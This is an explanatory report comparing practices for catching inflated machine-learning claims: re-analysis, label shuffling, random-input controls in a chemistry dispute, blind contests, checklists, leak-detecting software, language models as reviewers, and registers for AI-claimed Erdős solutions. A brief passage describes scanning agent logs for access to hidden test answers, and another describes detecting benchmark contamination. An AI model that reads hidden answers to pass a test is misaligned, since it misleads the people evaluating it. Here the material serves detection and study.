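A practice for preventing or detecting inflated claims has worked if it exposed an actual false claim or measurably reduced errors. A journal's recommendation or widespread use isn't enough to show this, since people can adopt a practice that catches nothing.

### Outsiders who redo the analysis

Re-analysis of shared code and data has the best record of catching errors. It exposed the errors in the four civil-war papers and in the tumor-microbe paper that Nature later retracted. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes another case, a paper claiming that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, although earlier studies had found hits hard to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan, who write the newsletter, found that the model had been tested on data identical or similar to its training data.

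Outsiders can also find errors early. UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019) describes how Kangway Chuang, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, spotted flaws in the graphs and tables of a chemistry paper within days of its early release online. Chuang and his colleague Michael Keiser helped the paper's authors fix minor bugs in their code, and the journal published an erratum.

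The main drawback of re-analysis is the expert time it takes. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that peer reviewers often never receive the code, and that finding errors in it takes longer than most reviews allow. Re-analysis is also impossible if the code or data are missing, so Graber and colleagues could retrain only two of the published models of binding strength. Re-analysis often comes late, too. Nature retracted the tumor-microbe paper four years after publishing it.

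Re-analysis can miss an error introduced into the data before the first step in the shared code. Wang criticized the methods of the first civil-war paper but reused its dataset, in which missing values had been filled in incorrectly. Outsiders mostly choose papers that already look suspicious, so their successes are weak evidence about papers with believable scores.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an experiment that should fail. If a biologist leaves out the vital ingredient and still gets the result, something else must be producing it. In machine learning, researchers remove the information that is supposed to matter and check that the score drops.

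One audit is to shuffle the labels, so that each record gets another record's outcome. *Machine learning methods in chemoinformatics* advises being highly suspicious of any method that still scores well afterward, because no real signal is left to learn. This control has exposed serious leaks. Using random labels, Ambroise and McLachlan found how much gene selection could inflate a result, and Yagis and colleagues found that their networks could recognize people from brain scan slices.

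How the labels should be shuffled depends on the leak being tested for. They must be shuffled before any feature selection, because otherwise the selection will already have used the true labels. With brain scans, all slices from one person must receive the same random label. If each slice got its own random label, recognizing the person would not help a network predict it, so the network's accuracy would be about 50% even though the leak was still there.

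Shuffling also can't detect an input that reveals the answer. Ye and colleagues' model of high blood pressure included blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. Shuffling would have broken the link between every input and the diagnosis, including the link from those drugs, so the AUC would have dropped to about 0.5, just as in a sound study.

The shuffling test can miss near-duplicates in the same way. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* shuffled the measured activities of its compounds 100 times. It scored its models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. The best score after shuffling was −0.003, so the model passed. The paper warns that a model can pass this test and still depend on similarities between its training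 and test compounds.

Another control is to compare the model with a baseline too simple to have learned what researchers claim the model has learned. In one of the civil-war papers, predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome beat every corrected model. Averaging the binding strengths of the five most similar complexes predicted binding strength about as well as some published neural networks.

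Such a rule takes almost no effort to run, but a baseline can mislead if it uses the same leaky data. In the civil-war papers, the comparison with logistic regression made the false claim look stronger, because the leak helped the complex models more.

### Random numbers in place of chemistry

The chemistry paper that Chuang examined was used to test a third control, which replaces the inputs with random numbers. *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues, Science, 2018) reported that a model could predict the yield of a widely used reaction, or how much of the possible product it makes. The reaction uses palladium to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. The researchers, from Princeton University and the drug company Merck, ran it with nearly every combination of 15 starting materials, four catalysts, three bases and 22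 additives, some of which interfere with the reaction. The model, a random forest, took as inputs calculated properties of each molecule, such as how its atoms vibrate.

In *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) replaced each molecule's chemical descriptors with random numbers, which stayed the same wherever the molecule appeared. The model's predictions hardly changed. Chuang and Keiser concluded that the original study could not distinguish a model that used chemistry from one that did not.

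The random numbers worked because they identified each additive. Each additive appeared in about 180 reactions. Ahneman and colleagues put a random 70% of all reactions in the training set, so about 126 of each additive's reactions were in the training set and 54 were in the test set. A model could learn from the 126 that a particular additive ruins the reaction, and apply this to the 54 without knowing anything about the molecule. That is legitimate if the goal is to fill in untested combinations of familiar molecules, but it is no evidence that the model can predict what a new molecule will do.

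Ahneman and colleagues had also tested the model on additives absent from its training data, and R² was still 0.81. But models without any chemical information did about as well on this test too. Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) explained in their *Response to Comment*, also published in Science, that six of the eight additives in the test had similar, average effects. A model with no chemical information about a new additive predicts roughly the average, which was usually close to the correct value here. Estrada and colleagues conceded that this had not been the best test of whether the model works on new molecules.

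They then built harder tests. Four of the additives are strong poisons for the reaction, and all four had been on the same laboratory plate. If the model trains without that plate, it never encounters a strong poison, and R² drops to 0.19. Estrada and colleagues made 14 new test sets by exchanging one, two or three of these poisons for other additives, so that the training data always contained at least one. They also varied what the model knew about the additives:

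| Information about the additives | Average R² on the 14 test sets |
|---|---|
| Chemical properties | 0.63 |
| None | 0.54 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 |
| A name tag for each additive | 0.36 |

In their reply, Estrada and colleagues emphasize the gap between 0.63 with chemical properties and 0.36 with name tags. But name tags did worse than no information at all, which gave 0.54. That is the fairer baseline, and chemical properties improve on it by 0.09. The 14 test sets also overlap, and Estrada and colleagues based them on the plate where the two kinds of model had already differed a lot. When they instead ranked the additives by average yield and spread them evenly over four test sets, R² averaged 0.69 with chemical properties and 0.61 with name tags.

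They also shuffled the yields, which lowered R² to −0.01, and took this as proof that the model had learned something meaningful. It had, but this test can't rule out the criticism, because shuffling the yields also breaks the link between a name tag and its usual yield. The random-number model would presumably have passed too.

The same laboratory later adopted its critics' control. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) left out one additive at a time and compared seven machine-learning methods with two baselines. One baseline was a random forest given random numbers, and the other averaged the yields of reactions under the same conditions. Only the random forest given chemical properties beat both. It beat the random-number baseline by 2% to 6%, which Żurański and colleagues consider too small to make it more useful for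 prediction.

They applied the same test to 740 reactions that replace part of an alcohol with fluorine, and none of the seven methods did significantly better than the baselines. This stricter test undercut a claim the laboratory had used in its defense. In 2018, Estrada and colleagues had cited an earlier study of this dataset as another case where chemical properties clearly outperformed labels that only identify each chemical.

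The small advantage in the original data partly reflected chemistry. Żurański and colleagues traced it to features of the additives, especially one describing a particular carbon atom. This led them to a hypothesis about how some additives poison the reaction, which laboratory experiments supported. They grant that chemists might have reached the hypothesis without the model. During the dispute, Olexandr Isayev, a chemist who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the truth was "probably somewhere in between", and the later results support that view.

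The random-number control exposed a real error by showing that the published evidence did not support the claim about chemistry, and it changed how the laboratory tests its models. It needs only the original data and a second run of the program. Chuang and Keiser recommend such checks more widely in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*. However, Keiser told UCSF that a failed control doesn't show that chemical features are irrelevant, only that the study has not proved they matter. The control also needs varied test items, because a sound model and one that has learned nothing useful will score alike on items that are all close to average.

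### Prospective tests and blind contests

In a prospective test, researchers commit to their predictions before the outcomes are known, so nobody can leak the answers. A blind contest tests many teams this way at once.

The best-known example in biology is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have recently worked out a protein's structure, or are about to, hold it back while the organizers publish the protein's sequence. Teams submit their predicted structures by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. The result was convincing because the team could not have trained its model on the unreleased structures.

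In 2024, CASP also asked teams to predict how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins. The best set of predictions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measurements, which means it put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest result in a field where near-duplicates had raised some published scores.

Contests mostly prevent errors rather than expose them, so their effect is hard to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend contests wherever possible, but they also report that a field can fixate on the contest's accuracy measure and neglect other qualities of a model.

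Secret test data can still be flawed, as the patient IDs in Perlich's breast-cancer contest showed, and can contain near-duplicates of training data. A prospective test therefore also needs a simple baseline.

The other limit is that someone has to run the experiments or wait for the events, which is practical for protein structures but slow for civil wars. A result also supports only the claim that was tested. Making MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide in a laboratory fairly tested whether the material could exist, but it did not establish that the material was new.

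### Info sheets and checklists

Since most studies will never be tested in a blind contest, Kapoor and Narayanan designed model info sheets, in which researchers argue in writing that their result does not come from leakage. The 21 questions cover three arguments: the test data had no influence on the model's development, every input is legitimate, and the test set matches the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan write that most papers in ML-based science make none of these arguments in full.

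They tried the sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have revealed every type of leakage. This is weak evidence, because they already knew the errors. Two of the four research teams had reused a dataset in which someone else had filled in the missing values. If those researchers did not know how, they could have given a wrong answer in good faith to the question about separate test data.

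Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this risk and warn that wrong answers could give reviewers false confidence. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning may miss a subtle leak. Even so, a precise wrong answer is easier to challenge than no answer.

REFORMS is a broader checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on and released in 2023. Its 32 items also cover errors of interpretation, such as presenting a clinical model as ready for use when nobody has tested it outside one setting. AI Snake Oil calls a checklist "far from enough" to fix the problems, but argues that reporting standards have improved research in other fields.

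That is a reason to try REFORMS, but it doesn't show whether the checklist works. A journal could measure the effect by requiring the checklist for a random half of its submissions and having outsiders look for leaks in the code of both halves. Counting completed forms would show only that authors had filled them in. The trial on the civil-war papers can't show the effect either, because it did not change what anyone published.

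### Software that looks for leaks

Static analysis examines code without running it. If a program calculates an average from a whole table before splitting it, the analysis tool can trace the data through those steps and issue a warning.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) tested such a tool on notebooks, documents in which many data scientists write and run code. The tool's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) was 97.6%, and its recall (the share of leaks it found) was 67.8%. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports a precision of 93% for a 2025 method by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, which tracks whether data come from the training or test set as they pass through the code. *LeakageDetector* (2025), which presents an open-source tool of this kind, describes another analysis whose developers evaluated it on 2,111 notebooks from the contest site Kaggle.

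These figures count leaks in code, not false conclusions. A correct warning about rescaling data before the split counts fully in a tool's favor, even though that error barely affects most scores. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* also warns that its tool can miss repeated use of the test set or report it where it did not happen. This limitation is more serious because picking the best model on test data was among the errors that inflated scores most in Roth's experiments.

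Code also doesn't show what the data mean. The software can't determine from a column's name that two scans belong to one patient, or that doctors prescribe a drug only after a diagnosis. Running the program and tracing individual rows would help find some errors, but that takes more computing, and many public notebooks no longer run.

Korkmaz's bioLeak package for biomedical data requires more input from the user but runs more checks. The user names the column that identifies patients, laboratory batches or studies. The package then keeps related records together and fits each preprocessing step on training data only. Afterward, it can shuffle the labels, search for duplicates, look for single inputs that almost perfectly predict the outcome, and check whether the cross-validation folds coincide with batches. It can also compare a careful analysis with a deliberately leaky one.

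The package's warnings need interpretation. If a researcher deliberately holds out one study at a time, the parts of the data will match the studies perfectly, as they should. If the user doesn't know that several rows come from one person, the package can't group them, though its duplicate search may find some. Korkmaz's example illustrates the danger with simulated patients, so it isn't evidence that the package has caught a real mistake.

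An automatic test has caught errors in published work by checking reported scores. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores* showed by arithmetic that several published scores for predicting preterm birth could not have come from the procedure it considered. The test requires no data or code, but it can miss leakage because a leaky analysis can also produce consistent scores.

Tools for language models face a similar trade-off between missed leaks and false alarms. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao and Xiang, 2026) presents a detector for contamination in programming benchmarks. It uses signs such as how similar a model's code is to the reference solution and how predictable the text is to the model. The detector did better than eight existing methods in most experiments. It also recognized test problems already known to be in the training data of the model StarCoder-7B, which tested it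 on real contamination but did not uncover a new case.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, scanned files and logs for signs that an agent had access to hidden answers. The scanner, set to report anything doubtful, produced 348 warnings across seven tasks. People then had to read the warnings, and they found no real leak. Many agents had used the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented themselves.

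### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read both a paper's explanation and its code, so it might notice problems that simpler software can't. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a 2021 paper on recognizing gestures from drone video. The paper reported 99% accuracy on data from six people, with 90% of the samples used for training and 10% for testing. All six models concluded that the same people were probably in both sets.

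They were probably right. If the six people contributed about equally, each supplied about 17% of the samples, so a test set with 10% of the samples could not contain all of one person's data. But the paper did not describe the split in detail, and Varga did not have the code or a corrected score to confirm the leak.

The test also used only one paper, which was flawed, so the six models' agreement doesn't show how well they would detect leakage in other papers or how often they would wrongly report it in sound ones. Varga made the task easier by asking the models whether the procedure was "free from data leakage" and telling them to examine the accuracy curves and the table of errors. If an earlier critique of the paper was online, some of the models may have learned from it.

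Luo and colleagues ran a much larger test that included sound projects, and the results were worse. When their reviewing model was given only the paper, it reported leakage in 47% of the projects that had it and 56% of those that did not. When it was also given the logs and code, those figures were 83% and 22%.

### Checks on claims by AI systems

Claims that an AI system has solved an open problem need different checks, because the usual error is an overlooked earlier solution. People have caught several of these errors through public registers. Thomas Bloom's website has a page with comments for each Erdős problem, and another user corrected Barreto's claim about problem 333 there within hours. Feng and colleagues list four problems (281, 333, 397 and 1026) for which someone announced an AI-assisted solution as new before people found an older one.

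Terence Tao's register, a community wiki, tracks AI results on the Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that, by its count, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding existing solutions.

A register depends on its readers. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people are posting more and more AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Tao has since stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on his own work. A register also can't reveal a solution that none of its readers know.

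The effect of specialist review before an announcement is better documented. In Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four. Only part of that drop came from review before publication, because the count fell again after the results were public. If the team had announced all nine, at least five of the claims would have been false or misleading.

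The review was slow. While the team was still checking, other people published solutions to some of the same problems, so the team gave up its claim to have been first. Specialists can also disagree about correctness. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, and one rejected it because a key step was not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after debating it, so the team published a solution from another run.

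OpenAI had nine mathematicians comment on its proof about unit distances and published their assessment with the announcement. This review is not known to have caught a false claim, so it is weaker evidence of how well review detects errors. It shows that a company can arrange serious review before it publishes, which would have prevented the embarrassment over the ten "unsolved" problems. But a company that picks the reviewers also decides what they see, so they can judge the proof and its novelty without learning how many attempts failed or what the model had read.

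Publishing all the attempts corrects a different error, judging a system's ability only by its successes. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues prominently reported their full count, including the wrong answers. They also released the unedited answers. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that figure applies to every attempt and was, say, $300, the nine solutions cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 each.

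These counts make exaggerated claims easier to avoid, but they have not shown that any particular solution was old or wrong. Readers also have to trust that the count is complete, since a team could leave out early trials or start counting only once its system worked well. Organizers remove much of that doubt when they seal the problems and run the systems themselves, as in the second batch of First Proof.

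### The practices compared

| Practice | Error it can catch | Evidence that it works | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis by outsiders | Most leaks in code and data | Strong: exposed false claims about civil war, tumor microbes and hit songs | Needs code, data and time, and can inherit faulty data |
| Shuffled labels | Leaks from feature selection, or from related records if they share a label | Strong in experiments that reproduced common errors | Inputs that give away the answer, and many near-duplicates |
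| Random inputs or a simple baseline | Scores that do not depend on the claimed knowledge | Strong: undercut the evidence for two chemistry claims | Test items that are too alike, or a baseline with the same leak |
| Prospective tests and blind contests | Access to the test answers | Good for prevention, as in CASP, but the number of errors avoided is unknown | Near-duplicates, faulty contest data and slow outcomes |
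| Model info sheets and REFORMS | Undisclosed or unexamined choices | Weak: a trial on four papers with known errors | Honest mistakes and unverifiable answers |
| Static analysis of code | Mixing of training and test data | Precision of 93% to 98% in two studies, with recall of 68% in one | The meaning of the data, and how much a leak matters |
| bioLeak | Related records, duplicates and suspicious inputs | Demonstrations with leaks added on purpose | Groups that the user does not know about |
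| Language models as reviewers | Faults visible in a paper, logs or code | Six models agreed on one paper, but a larger test found chance-level results without logs and code | Frequent false alarms |
| Public registers | Old solutions announced as new | Good: quick correction of the claim about problem 333 | Claims nobody reads, and solutions nobody remembers |
| Specialist review before announcement | Old solutions and misread problems | Good in one study: it ruled out some of nine apparently new solutions, though the count fell again after publication | Forgotten work, and whatever the company withholds |
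| Release of all attempts | Ability judged from selected successes | Showed that 13 of 200 graded answers were useful | Trials left out of the count |
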